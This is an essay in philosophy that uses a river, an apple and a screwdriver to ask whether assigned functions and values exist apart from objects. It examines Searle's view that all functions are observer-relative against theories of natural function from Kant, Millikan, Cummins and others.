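# Functions and values that people assign to natural objects, and whether they exist apart from the objects

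## The question, with a river, an apple and a screwdriver

People describe the things around them by their purpose and value. A river is good for swimming, an apple is for eating, and a certain piece of steel with a handle is a screwdriver. Philosophers ask what such remarks are about. The river would still have its water and its current if nobody had ever swum in it, but it is much less clear that it would be for anything, or that it would be good or bad.

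The question belongs to metaphysics, the part of philosophy that asks what exists and what kinds of things there are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, made things have never had a well-defined branch of philosophy, and discussion of their functions is a small part of a much larger literature on the functions of living things. Aristotle drew the oldest dividing line, between things that exist by nature and things that exist by craft. Philosophers today usually define an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. The line is blurred in practice. Someone who uses a shell from the beach as a paperweight has hardly modified it, while a stone hammer grows rounder with use although nobody set out to shape it.

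### Three examples

The river is the Wharfe at Ilkley, a town in the north of England. Nobody made it, but in December 2020 the British government designated a stretch of it as a bathing water, a legal status no English river had held before. The environment ministry's announcement, *Part of River Wharfe at Ilkley becomes first river bathing site* (Defra, 2020), reports that 998 of 1,073 responses to the public consultation were in favour.

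The apple is also natural, but it seems to have had a function before people picked it. Spengler (2019), in *Origins of the Apple*, argues that large fruits in the apple's family evolved because large mammals of the late Miocene, several million years ago, ate them and carried the seeds away. A seedling directly under its parent tree gets too little light and usually dies. Over the past three thousand years, people selected hybrids with larger fruit and preserved them by grafting and cloning, because a tree grown from seed may bear fruit much like its wild ancestors'. Howard, Vanderzande and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the contributions of progenitor Malus species to cultivated apple*, found that every cultivated variety they analysed was a mixture of three wild species. This fits the usual account of apples travelling west along the Silk Road and crossing with local trees. Both animals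 and growers therefore shaped the modern apple, and it is hard to separate their contributions.

There is no such doubt about the screwdriver, because someone made it to drive screws. It has been a stock example since Searle (1995) pointed out in *The Construction of Social Reality* that the same object has a certain mass, is part wood and part metal, and is a screwdriver, and that the last fact seems to be of a different sort from the others.

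### Effect, use, function, value and status

It is easy to confuse five things about such objects. An *effect* is anything the object causes. A *use* is something somebody does with it. Its *function* is what it is for or is supposed to do, which it can do well, badly or not at all. Its *value* is what it is worth, and its *status* is the standing that law or custom gives it.

| | The Wharfe | An apple | A screwdriver |
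|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | moves silt, cools its banks, sometimes drowns people | feeds wasps, ferments on the ground | turns screws, conducts electricity |
| Use | swimming, fishing | eating, making cider | driving screws, opening paint tins |
| Function | disputed; perhaps none | getting seeds carried off; perhaps also feeding people | driving screws |
| Value | pleasure, beauty, a home for fish | nourishment, a price | saved labour, a price |
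| Status | designated bathing water | property of whoever owns the tree | property; a banned item in many aircraft cabins |

Things have far more effects than functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up spectacles without being for that. Similarly, the River Wharfe can drown people, but no one supposes it is for drowning them. A thing can also have a function it can't perform. A screwdriver with a snapped tip turns no screws but is still supposed to turn them, which makes it a broken screwdriver and not merely an oddly shaped rod.

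*Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) gives a case in which an object's use differs from its function. A coin will turn a slotted screw, and people use coins that way, but a coin is not a screwdriver. Philosophers call driving screws the *proper function* of the screwdriver and an *accidental use* of the coin. Their shapes cannot explain the difference, because both fit the slot. The river is harder to classify. People swim in it, but nothing about the water determines whether swimming is its function or only one more thing that people do with it.

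Value is separate from function. A superb screwdriver is worth little to someone with no screws, and the residents of Ilkley may prize their river without thinking that it is for anything. Philosophers also distinguish between kinds of value. The screwdriver has *instrumental value* because it helps someone put up shelves. A swim on a hot day may have *final value* because the swimmer wants it for its own sake. *Intrinsic value*, if anything has it, is the value a thing has through its own nature alone.

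The Wharfe is most instructive about status. By the time of the Environment Agency's *2025 bathing waters classifications* (2025), the stretch at Ilkley had received the lowest rating, Poor, five years running. It was still an official bathing place, although official measurements showed that it was a bad place to bathe. Five Poor ratings in a row would once have ended the designation automatically, but under amended rules a minister now decides whether to extend it, so the stretch can keep its status despite the ratings.

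A banknote is different, since general acceptance is enough to make it work as money. Philosophers say a thing has a *status function* when it can do its job only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. In Kroes's account of Searle's view, a screwdriver works because of its physical structure. The river is more like the screwdriver than the banknote in this respect, because acceptance can make it a designated bathing water but cannot remove the sewage.

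### Why function and value belong together

Function and value differ, but they raise the same puzzle because both involve a standard. Franssen's *The normativity of artefacts* starts from the ordinary remark that a drill can be good or poor, and can work correctly or malfunction. Nobody says this of a lump of iron ore unless they want it for something. Physicists can describe the drill completely, down to its atoms, without using the words "good" or "malfunction", and they can do the same for the River Wharfe.

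English bathing waters show how people attach a standard to a natural object. According to the Environment Agency's *Lincs and Rutland bathing waters in excellent or good condition* (2026), staff take weekly samples from mid-May to the end of September and test them for *E. coli* and intestinal enterococci, two groups of bacteria linked to health risks for bathers. Results from the last four seasons determine whether a site is classed as Excellent, Good, Sufficient or Poor. Poor means that the water "has not met the minimum standard", according to the *2025 statistics on English coastal and inland bathing waters*. In 2026, 89 per cent of the 463 designated sites were classed as Excellent or Good.

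The same authority also judges rivers and lakes by a different standard. *Only 14.3% of England's surface waters meet ecological standards, new data shows* (Bicer, 2026) reports on the test of "good ecological status", which covers fish, invertebrates, water plants, oxygen and temperature, among other things. A water body must pass on every element, and only 14.3 per cent of 4,658 did. Every river and lake in the assessment failed on chemical status, partly because of metals from old mines, yet the two bathing sites in landlocked Rutland have been rated Excellent or Good every year since their designation in 2023. These results are consistent, because a lake can be good for swimmers and still be bad by a chemical standard. Whether it is simply a good lake, apart from any purpose or standard, may have no answer.

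The number of bacteria in a river is a fact about the water alone, but whether that number is *too high* also depends on a standard. Philosophers disagree about where such standards come from. Searle thinks they always come from observers, even for hearts. Many philosophers of biology think some come from natural selection and don't depend on observers, in which case apples would have had a function long before there were people to eat them.

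The likeness is limited, though, because an object can do its job well even when the job isn't worth doing. A thumbscrew can be an excellent instrument of torture, for example, and the world may still be worse for having it.

### Depending on minds, and being a matter of opinion

Much of the argument concerns whether functions and values depend on minds, and two words used in it can mislead. The first is *intentionality*, the capacity of a mind to be directed at or about something. It has no special link with intending. A bather may believe that the Wharfe is cold, fear its current and remember swimming in it last summer. All three states are about the river, and she need not intend anything to be in them. Searle's example of a mental state without intentionality is undirected anxiety, which is not about anything.

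The second is "dependent". Cultivated apples depend on minds historically, because growers chose which trees to graft, but if every person vanished tonight, the apples on the trees would keep their weight and sugar. The designation of the Wharfe depends on people more closely, since no designated bathing water could exist without people who make and recognise laws. Features that depend on people in this closer way are *observer-relative*, meaning that they exist only in relation to the attitudes of those who observe, use or make the thing. *Observer-independent* features exist regardless of anyone's attitude. *Social Ontology* (2006), a later paper by Searle, lists force, mass, the chemical bond and photosynthesis as examples.

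It is tempting to conclude that whatever depends on minds is a matter of opinion, and this does not follow. Consider three remarks about the river at Ilkley:

- The water contained a certain concentration of *E. coli* on a certain morning.
- The site was rated Poor in 2025.
- It is the loveliest river in Yorkshire.

The bacteria would have been there without any observers, but the rating depends on people, who drew up the classes. Even so, anyone who thinks the site was rated Excellent is plainly mistaken and can look it up. Most people would say that only the remark about loveliness depends on the speaker's taste. Searle makes the same point with a pain in his lower back, which exists only because he feels it, yet it is a plain fact that he has it. He says the same of the screwdriver, which is a screwdriver only because of people, though no one person decides that it is.

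*Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson, 2003) argues that the way institutions and artefacts depend on human beliefs protects people from some kinds of ignorance and error about them. For example, the lawmakers who defined bathing waters could hardly be wrong about what counts as one, though they could be wrong about what is in the Wharfe.

The philosopher Seumas Miller objects in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* that calling "being a screwdriver" an observer-relative feature seems either false or trivial. It is trivial if it means only that people make and use screwdrivers on purpose.

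### Four things "distinct" could mean

Suppose someone says that the river's being for swimming is distinct from the river. They could mean at least four things.

They could mean that there is **a second object in the same place**. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker holds a view like this about made things. In her example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an eight-sided piece of metal gets red paint and white lettering in a country with the right laws, and a new thing, a traffic sign, comes to exist. The metal *constitutes* the sign without being identical to it, as a lump of clay is often said to constitute a statue. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker treats telephones the same way and adds that a thing can depend on minds and still really exist. Applied to the Wharfe, the view would be that a bathing water came into existence in 2020 where there had been only a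 river. The bathing water would be younger than the river, and a minister could end its existence without changing the river. One objection is that a child who falls in at Ilkley does not seem to fall into two things, and it takes some argument to show when one thing is really two. The view also suits the legal designation better than it suits being good to swim in, since nobody thinks that a clean summer creates a new object.

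A more modest reading is that being good for swimming is **a further property of the river**, as being shallow is. It would depend on other properties such as depth, current and bacteria, and the river would keep it if all the swimmers moved away. This reading fits the Poor rating well as information about the water, but it doesn't fit the designation well, because the designation changed nothing in the water on the day it took effect. Rebecca Pow, the minister who announced it, warned that water quality would not change overnight. The property also seems incomplete, because water that suits a trout may be far too cold for a child.

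That last difficulty suggests **a relation between the river and those who use or value it**. Relations are real enough. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in another town, even if nothing happens to him, and the Wharfe became a bathing water in much the same way. The relation could be to human bodies, which have a certain size and warmth and which certain bacteria make ill. A river in an empty valley could then be safe for any person who happened to arrive, whatever anyone thought about it. Or the relation could be to the attitudes of people who regard the river as a place to swim or who vote to protect it. For tools, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine the two. They call an artefact's function a "highly relational property" that depends both on the thing's physical makeup and on what designers and users believe and do.

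Finally, "the river" and "the swimming place" could be **two descriptions of the same thing**, just as "half full" and "half empty" can describe the same glass. This is the only reading on which function is not distinct from the object at all. It adds the least to what exists, so it appeals to anyone who thinks that physics lists everything there is. But descriptions can be false, as "Rated Excellent in 2025" is of the Wharfe at Ilkley, and anyone who holds this view still has to explain what makes one description true and another false. The explanation will probably involve the water and the people who test it and swim in it, and then it is hard to see how this view differs from treating function as a relation.

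A function or value is "ontologically distinct" from an object if it exists as something further, and the clearest case would be a second object. Properties and relations count as further things only if they exist, and philosophers have never agreed on whether they do. The same reading need not apply to everything in the table. The designation of the Wharfe seems to be a relation to people who recognise that designation, while the safety of its water might be a relation to human bodies that holds whether or not anyone recognises it.

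The choice also affects how we describe an AI system that appears to give things a use, such as a chatbot that recommends the Wharfe to swimmers. If a river is for swimming only in relation to someone who regards it that way, the chatbot gives the river a use only if the chatbot can regard things as being for something. If being good for swimming is a property of the water, the chatbot has no use to give, and its recommendation is simply right or wrong.

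## Searle's claim that every function depends on observers

John Searle argues that people assign every function, even the heart's. Most of his argument is in the first chapter of *The Construction of Social Reality*, which starts with a description of the world based on physics and biology. The world consists of particles in fields of force, and some of these particles form systems such as mountains, rivers and babies. Some systems are alive, and some living systems are conscious, so they can represent things other than themselves. Searle asks how screwdrivers and money fit into this world. His initial description includes rivers but not the function of being for swimming.

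### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Searle's rough test for whether a feature is observer-independent (he calls this "intrinsic") or observer-relative is whether it could exist if there had never been any humans or other sentient creatures. In such a world, a thing could be a stone but not a paperweight. The moon would still cause tides, and earthquakes would still occur where tectonic plates meet, but the earthquakes wouldn't be bad for house prices.

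The test needs an exception for mental states such as beliefs and pains, which couldn't exist without minds but which Searle counts as observer-independent. A thing is a screwdriver only because people use, make or regard it as one, but they do so whether or not anyone else regards them as doing it. Without the exception, every observer would need another observer, and the explanation would never end.

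Searle's other distinction is between how a thing exists and how people can settle a judgment about it. He calls something *ontologically subjective* if it exists only relative to minds, and a judgment *epistemically subjective* if its truth depends on the attitudes or feelings of those who make it or hear it. Being a screwdriver is only ontologically subjective, so "this is a screwdriver" can still be a fact. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is only epistemically subjective, since both mountains exist without us. Gouvea (2016), in *On the intentionality-relative features of the world*, observes that the epistemic distinction applies to judgments and not directly to things. The same thing can be the subject of both kinds of judgment, as when it is a matter of fact that his paper is about such features and a matter of opinion that it is interesting.

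### One object, and what God would see

Searle says that observer-relative features add no new material objects to the world. He defended the point in a 2003 exchange with the philosopher Barry Smith, who read him as offering a theory of "social objects". Searle replied that the thing in his hand is both a piece of paper and a dollar bill, which are two facts about one object. When he is alone in his room, the room contains a citizen, a state employee, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, but only one person. By the same reasoning, the Wharfe and the bathing water at Ilkley are not two things in one place. The claim covers only material objects, and Searle grants in the same exchange that a corporation may have no physical realisation.

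Searle writes that God, looking from outside the world, could not see screwdrivers, cars or bathtubs, because "intrinsically speaking there are no such things". God would instead see us treating certain objects as screwdrivers, cars and bathtubs.

This is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the object is plainly a screwdriver. I think the remark is best read as a claim about what a complete inventory would have to contain. Suppose God lists every object, every observer-independent feature and every mental state, including the carpenter's belief that this bar of steel is for driving screws. The list needs no further entry for "screwdriver", but it doesn't follow that God has failed to see one. Similarly, a list of everyone's parents and siblings needs no separate entry for uncles, but uncles still exist. If being a screwdriver consists in standing in a certain relation to makers and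 users, then God, who sees the object, the people and the relation, sees a screwdriver. Searle's position is therefore closest to the view that a function is a relation between an object and people's attitudes, and his "could not see" overstates it.

### Rivers, trees and two sorts of assigned function

In Searle's general theory, conscious creatures *assign* functions to things. People build chairs and bathtubs to serve a function, but many natural objects exist before people assign functions to them. His examples are "That river is good to swim in" and "That type of tree can be used for lumber". Once people have assigned a function to a river, they can call it good or bad according to how well it serves that function.

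This describes the history of the Wharfe at Ilkley rather well. People chose swimming as the river's purpose, but how well the river served it depended on the bacteria in the water.

It is less clear that everyone who says a river is good to swim in assigns it a function. A customs officer may remark that an estuary is good for smuggling. He is judging how well the estuary would serve a purpose, but he doesn't hold that purpose himself, and he would be surprised to hear that he had given the estuary a function. Judging how well a thing would serve a purpose seems to require less than making that purpose its function. This difference matters in the case of the heart, because Searle's arguments often move from such a judgment to the claim that someone has assigned a function.

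Searle sets two conditions for saying that the function of X is to do Y. First, X and Y must belong to a system defined partly by purposes, goals or values. Policemen and professors therefore have functions, but human beings as such have none, unless we think of them as part of some larger system in which, say, their function is to serve God. Second, X must be *supposed* to bring Y about. The function of a safety valve is to prevent explosions, even if the valve is so badly made that it never prevents one.

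Searle then divides assigned functions by the kind of interest behind them. *Agentive* functions are uses that agents make of things, such as using a stone as a paperweight. They include status functions, such as that of money, which need collective acceptance. *Nonagentive* functions are those we assign to natural processes when we explain them, as when we say that the heart functions to pump blood. Agentive functions usually lapse unless people keep using the thing that way, whereas hearts keep pumping even when nobody pays attention to them. People can also use a thing without knowing its function. Searle supposes, for example, that most drivers don't know that the drive shaft carries power to the axles.

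Searle accepts that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone observes them, and that physiologists since William Harvey have discovered things. In his view, they discover causes and call some of them functions because they already value life. He gives three arguments for this.

### If hearts were for thumping

The argument from a reversal of values runs as follows.

1. Biologists who say that the heart's function is to pump blood take it for granted that survival and reproduction are valuable.
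2. If we thought instead that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the function of the heart would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better heart.
3. Hearts themselves would have the same causes and effects in both cases.
4. So the heart's function depends on what we value, and not only on facts about hearts.

The third premise is safe, but the second is a problem because it combines two claims. People who worshipped thumping would no doubt prefer noisy hearts and call them better, but whether thumping would then be the function of hearts is a separate question. Values can change how someone rates a thing without changing what he takes its function to be. A burglar, for example, prefers a lock that gives way easily, but he knows that its function is to keep him out.

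Searle could reply that the locksmith and the householder have already decided what the lock is for, while the heart has no maker and everyone in his story values thumping above all else. But this reply works only if a function has to come from somebody's values, which is what he set out to prove.

What people would say about a thing can also differ from what would be true of it. If everyone began to call tails legs, horses would still have four legs. Searle writes that the heart's function *would be* to thump, but he writes only that we *would say* one of cancer's functions was to speed death if we valued death above all. The second claim is easy to accept, but it proves much less because it is only about what we would say.

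Weber (2017), in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, objects to the argument on different grounds. He treats a statement of function as relating four things: a part, its activity, the system it belongs to and a *goal state*, such as survival. For example, with respect to survival, the function of the heart in a mammal is to pump blood. Without a goal state, the statement is neither true nor false. Once survival is specified, it is true if the mammal's capacity to survive depends on the heart's pumping, even though other organs also contribute. Weber concludes that the truth of such statements doesn't depend on our values, though our values may explain why these truths are worth knowing.

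On this analysis the thumping story changes very little. With respect to noise, the heart's function is already to thump, and the worshippers would merely care about a truth that cardiologists ignore. I find this a good answer to the argument as Searle states it, but it implies that there are countless functions, because there are countless goal states, and Weber accepts them all. If the same approach were extended from organisms to rivers, which he does not discuss, the Wharfe would have a function with respect to drowning people, and most of us wanted a notion of function that ruled that out.

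The argument therefore shows that people's evaluations depend on their values, which few would deny. For it to show the same of functions, our values would have to be the only thing that could distinguish pumping from everything else the heart does. Some philosophers think natural selection can also distinguish it. *Rethinking Biological Functions* summarises their view that pumping is a function because selection favoured hearts that pumped well, and that making pressure waves is not a function, since selection did not favour hearts for making them.

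### Mere causes, or causes plus our values

Searle's second argument is a dilemma, meant to catch any definition of function a biologist might offer.

1. A definition of "function" mentions either causes alone, or causes that further values we hold, such as life and health.
2. If it mentions causes alone, functions are just causes like any others, and there is nothing especially functional about them.
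3. If it mentions our values, functions are observer-relative.
4. So no definition gives us functions that are observer-independent.

Searle's evidence is that we describe hearts, like drills, in terms of success and failure, as when we talk of heart disease or a better heart. He also borrows from G. E. Moore, who argued that "good" could not be defined as, say, "pleasant", because one could always sensibly ask whether pleasant things were good. Searle similarly asks what is so functional about functions if we define them by their causes.

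The second premise is doubtful because a causal definition of function could still pick out a special class of effects. A footprint, for example, is a dent that a foot caused, and this definition distinguishes footprints from all other dents by their cause alone. Weber adds that even if functions were only causes, they would be real as long as causes are real.

Searle's argument borrowed from Moore is weaker still. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan proposed causal definitions of function, and Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* describes hers as closer to a theoretical definition than to an analysis of the concept. A theoretical definition can seem to leave out part of what the ordinary word means. Searle doesn't object to new technical terms, but he denies that hers captures what we ordinarily mean by a function.

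Searle thinks it misses the norm, and here the dilemma has force. A heart, unlike a footprint, can malfunction, and we need to know what makes this a failure rather than just another event. Weber's answer is thin, because he sees no norm in biological functions beyond the fact that a thing's disposition to do something may fail to show itself. That fits a healthy heart that stops for a moment, but it is harder to see how it applies to a heart so malformed that it never could have pumped. Seumas Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, thinks the norms Searle requires are too strong in any case. Miller allows that purposes can succeed or fail, and that someone who has an end ought, other things being equal, to take the means to it. He denies that functions as such bring in any stronger "ought".

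The first premise is also incomplete, because Searle considers only values that *we* hold. An apple tree can do badly in dry soil even if nobody has ever cared about apples, so the drought seems bad *for the tree*. If this is literally true, some standards of success do not depend on observers, and the dilemma leaves out a third possibility. Searle would answer that we are projecting our own regard for life onto the tree. He may be right, but the dilemma does not prove it.

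Searle's argument shows that a defender of natural functions needs an account of malfunction that doesn't rely on our values. A list of causes isn't enough by itself. Such an account is much harder to give for rivers than for hearts, because it is unclear what a malfunctioning river would be until somebody wants something from it.

### Oars and rowing

The third argument comes from logic, and Searle calls it a "perhaps decisive" clue.

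1. The function of oars is to row with.
2. Rowing consists in exerting pressure on water relative to a fixed fulcrum.
3. But it is not the function of oars to exert pressure on water relative to a fixed fulcrum.
4. So replacing one description of an activity with another can turn a true statement of function into a false one. Statements about causes, Searle says, survive such replacements.
5. Statements about what people think fail in the same way, so functions probably involve what people think.

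Philosophers call such sentences *intensional*, with an "s". Reports of belief are the familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same planet. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" turns a true report of her belief into a false one.

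The argument is open to doubt even before its last step. A pivoted paddle that stirs a tank exerts pressure on water about a fulcrum, but nobody would call that rowing. If "rowing" and "exerting pressure on water about a fulcrum" don't describe the same activity, we should expect replacing one with the other to fail, and we can learn nothing about minds from the failure. One might also accept the conclusion that Searle rejects. "The function of oars is to press on water about a fulcrum" would be a peculiar thing to tell a rower, but it could still be true.

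Even if the example works, the argument proves too much, because many statements that aren't about beliefs, desires or anything else in the mind can also become false when one term is replaced by another for the same thing. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been only six. Zimmermann (2017), in *Intensionality*, gives a case from arithmetic. According to elementary arithmetic, 31 is prime, but if there happen to be 31 people in the room, it does not follow that according to elementary arithmetic the number of people in the room is prime.

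Whether an explanation is correct also depends on how it describes the cause, even for events that need no observer, such as freezing. Suppose a puddle froze because the temperature fell below 0 °C, and 0 °C is also the average January temperature in some distant town. It would be wrong to explain the ice by saying that the temperature fell below that town's January average.

Searle's opponents can therefore explain the oars example too. If a statement of function partly explains why the thing is there, as Wright thought, it should resist replacement for the same reason other explanations do. The example then shows at most that a statement of function means more than that one thing causes another. Searle's view fits that result, but so do several views he rejects. The Stanford entry also warns against confusing intensionality with intentionality. Intensionality, with an "s", is a logical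 feature of words and sentences, and finding it in a sentence doesn't show that what the sentence describes involves a mind.

### Miller's charge that the claim is false or trivial

Miller objects to Searle's theory as it applies to tools, where it seemed strongest. On one reading of "observer-relative", a thing is a screwdriver if observers take it to be one. Miller imagines a commune of hippies who, while on drugs, see an ice cream cone as a screwdriver, but it is still an ice cream cone and will not turn a screw.

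Kroes suggests Searle meant only that belief is *necessary*. Miller has a counterexample to that too. Robinson Crusoe designs a tool for opening coconuts but becomes so pessimistic that he believes it can't work. Friday finds it and opens some coconuts with it, but he has taken Crusoe's hallucinogens and believes that he failed every time. The tool was designed and used to open coconuts, yet according to Miller nobody believes that it is a coconut opener. He concludes that artefacts depend on people's intentions and actions, not on anybody's beliefs about them. If Searle means only that makers and users have intentions, and that intentions are states of mind, Miller thinks the claim is true but trivial.

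The case is a problem for one of Searle's formulations. He says that, "appropriately understood", a thing must *seem* to have any given observer-relative feature in order to have it. Crusoe's tool doesn't seem to anyone to be a working coconut opener.

The best reply is that the object does seem to Crusoe and Friday to be *for* opening coconuts. Crusoe made it for that, and Friday picked it up and tried it on coconuts. Both are wrong about whether it works but not about what it is supposed to do, or they would have no reason to think it had failed. Searle's statement about the screwdriver already allows for this, since it mentions using and making as well as regarding, and he counts makers and designers among his "observers". The hippies don't refute his claim either, provided he claims only that some such attitude is necessary. He still needs to explain what the object itself must contribute,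 and Kroes presses him on that.

Searle's replacement of "observer-relative" with "intentionality-relative" in *Making the Social World* (2010) supports this reading. In a passage Gouvea quotes, Searle explains that the old term suggested outsiders assigning statuses, like anthropologists in a village. He had meant that the attitudes of the people involved are necessary for something to be money or a government. Gouvea adds that these attitudes need not be conscious at the time. A chess player still believes that knights move in an L-shape while she is thinking about lunch, and a screwdriver can likewise remain a screwdriver in a closed drawer.

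Searle's claim is close to trivial for screwdrivers, which is why he starts with them. Even so, some people find one consequence surprising. If a lava flow happened to leave a bar with exactly the shape and hardness of a screwdriver, the bar would not be a screwdriver until somebody started using it as one. Searle also makes the claim about hearts and computation. It is not trivial for hearts, where biologists have arguments against it.

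### Which minds can assign a function

Searle's observers need not be human. He credits "humans and some other animals" with the capacity to impose functions on objects, and he refers to sentient beings of any kind in his test for observer-relative features. So a sea otter that cracks shellfish on a stone might give the stone a function, even on a coast no person has ever visited. Miller uses the example of tool-using animals to argue against Searle's wider theory, because such animals seem to have functions without any rights or duties.

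Searle says that people can impose functions unconsciously, and that money may have evolved without anyone thinking that they were giving objects a new function. But he also says that for every agentive function, someone must be capable of understanding what the thing is for, or nobody could have assigned it. So the otter's stone has a function only if the otter can understand that the stone is for cracking shells, and using it skilfully may not be enough.

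## Functions that nobody assigned: fruit, hearts and the doubtful case of rivers

If Searle is right, nothing on a coast that no conscious being has ever visited has a function. Many philosophers think an apple tree growing there would still have functions, which they call natural functions. The difficulty is to explain why hearts and fruit have them without implying that every stone and stream does too. Immanuel Kant discussed this difficulty in 1790, with rivers and trees among his examples, in the book J. H. Bernard translated as *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1914).

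### Kant's rivers and Kant's tree

Rivers carry earth downstream and leave some of it inland and some at their mouths. Tides push the mud back onto the shore, and the area of fertile land slowly grows. Kant argues that the usefulness of this process to people doesn't show that it is a purpose of nature. We can't say that it happens for the sake of the plants either, because fish and shellfish used to live where the fields now are, and sea life loses as much as land life gains.

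Kant calls this kind of usefulness, which consists only in one thing's being good for another, *relative* purposiveness. It would show that the river had a purpose only if we already knew that the plants or people who benefit were themselves purposes of nature, and observation can't tell us that. In Lapland, for example, snow protects the crops and makes travel by sleigh easy, and tame reindeer pull the sleighs. On other frozen coasts the sea brings driftwood. All this helps the inhabitants, but it would show that nature provides for them only if there were some reason people had to live there. Kant suspects they ended up there only because they couldn't get on with one another.

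The same facts also fit opposite accounts of which things exist for the sake of others. Plants might exist to feed grazing animals, grazing animals to feed predators, and all of them to serve human beings. Or, as the naturalist Linnaeus held, grazing animals might exist to keep plants in check, predators to keep grazers in check, and human beings to keep the whole in balance, which would make us a means like the rest. Kant thinks that closer study of the land's slope shows only the effects of eruptions and floods, although the slope seems to be arranged for rivers.

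A tree is different because it is, in Kant's phrase, "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind. It grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree makes its leaves and dies if it keeps losing them. He calls this *inner* purposiveness and contrasts the tree with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace a missing wheel or produce more watches. The parts of a watch exist for the sake of the whole only because a maker outside the watch planned them that way.

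Kant says that the concept of a natural purpose is *regulative*, meaning that it guides our inquiries, and not *constitutive*, which would mean that it told us what trees are like in themselves. So he isn't claiming that trees really have purposes and rivers don't. In his view, someone who dissects a plant has to assume that every part is there for something, or he would have nothing to guide his investigation. He thinks human beings can't conceive of how even a blade of grass could come about except as if an idea of the whole had shaped the parts. He still encourages us to explain organisms mechanically as far as we can, though he doubts that we can ever finish.

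So Kant only partly supports those who believe in natural functions. He agrees with Searle that purposes in nature depend on how we judge it, but he doesn't think changing our values would let us judge it differently. According to Kant, someone who cared only about thumping would still have to think of a heart's parts as existing for the sake of the whole. Modern defenders of natural functions think that Darwin and later biologists have explained what Kant thought we could not, and that a description of nature can therefore include functions.

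### Four definitions

Larry Wright's definition of 1973, which Searle quotes, has two conditions. A thing X has the function Z just when:

1. X's doing Z explains why X is there;
2. X does Z as a result of being there.

The first condition rules out lucky effects, such as the nose's holding up spectacles.

Ruth Millikan requires copying as well. In a rough version that Searle also quotes, an item A has F as its *proper function* only if it meets one of two conditions, and meeting one is nearly enough:

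1. A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the properties copied, and A exists because they did F.
2. A is the product of an earlier device that had F as its own proper function and that normally, in those circumstances, gets F done by producing things like A.

Functions of the second sort are *derived*. The first condition covers hearts, and biologists will recognise it as natural selection. The definition doesn't mention genes, so other kinds of copying could qualify, perhaps including some machine learning.

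Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that the function of a part or process is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that contains it, and that we should stop asking why it is there. For example, we explain how a body can circulate blood by breaking that capacity down into simpler things that the heart, valves and vessels can do, and the heart's function is what it contributes to circulation.

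Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to combine an explanation of why the part is there with an account of what it does now. According to them, a part has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the part helps to maintain the organisation of the system;
2. that organisation in turn produces and maintains the part;
3. the system makes different parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

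The third condition excludes things like candle flames. A flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but it forms a single pattern in which Mossio and colleagues see no separate parts with separate jobs. A cell has such parts, including its membrane and its DNA.

The definitions give these results:

| | An apple's flesh | A heart that cannot pump | A river draining its valley |
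|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | for spreading seeds | unclear | its channel seems to have a function |
| Millikan | for spreading seeds | malfunctions | no function |
| Cummins | for spreading seeds, if that is the capacity we want to explain | no function in circulation | has many functions |
| Mossio and colleagues | no function in the single tree, perhaps one in the line of trees | malfunctions | probably no function |

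### The apple and the broken heart

Millikan's definition fits the wild apple well. Its flesh is copied, over many generations, from the flesh of earlier apples, and it exists because large mammals ate those apples and spread their seeds. An apple that rots under its parent tree has the same function but fails to perform it.

The organisational account has more trouble, because the tree makes the flesh but the flesh does nothing to keep that tree alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that traits which serve reproduction have no function in the individual organism. They suggest that these traits have their functions in a larger system of parents and offspring, which maintains itself by replacing its members. They admit that this theory still needs working out, and *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) develops it further. But this apple has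 flesh because of what earlier apples did, which was Millikan's explanation, so the two theories become harder to tell apart as the system covers more generations.

Suppose a baby is born with a heart so malformed that it has never pumped. On a strict reading of Wright's second condition, this heart doesn't have the function of pumping, because no pumping results from its being there. We could apply the condition to hearts in general, but then we need a reason to count this organ as a heart. Millikan can give one, because the organ comes from the same line of copies as hearts that did pump.

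The baby's heart contributes nothing to circulation, so on Cummins's definition it has no function there. We wanted to say that it has a function it can't perform. Mossio and colleagues can say this, because the body produces and maintains the heart while the heart fails to do its part for the body. They judge the failure by the class of system the body belongs to. Human beings can reorganise their lives without sight, but no human body can survive without the circulation of blood. This is sensible, but it isn't obvious what puts a baby who depends on a machine in the same class as babies who don't. Ancestry could put them in the same class, but appealing to it would bring back the history that the account was meant to avoid.

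The organisational account also counts more effects as functions than one might expect. Mossio and colleagues allow *secondary* functions, which help to maintain a more complicated way of living. The heart might have the secondary function of making a noise, because doctors listen to it and treat the problems they hear. The nose might have the secondary function of supporting spectacles, even though this is the standard example of something noses are not for.

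### Can a river qualify?

On Cummins's definition, the Wharfe has a function whenever someone wants to explain a capacity of its valley to which the river contributes. The river helps the valley drain rain by carrying the water away, but it also contributes to the valley's capacity to flood houses. Mossio and colleagues report the usual objection that this definition counts far too many things as functions. Some of Cummins's followers restrict functions to systems with several levels of organisation, but that may not exclude the valley, where small streams feed larger ones that feed the river. Carl Craver, who defends a version of the view, replies that the choice of capacity depends on background assumptions outside the theory. This concedes much of Searle's position, because we decide which of the river's effects to call its function, even though the effects themselves are facts about the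 valley.

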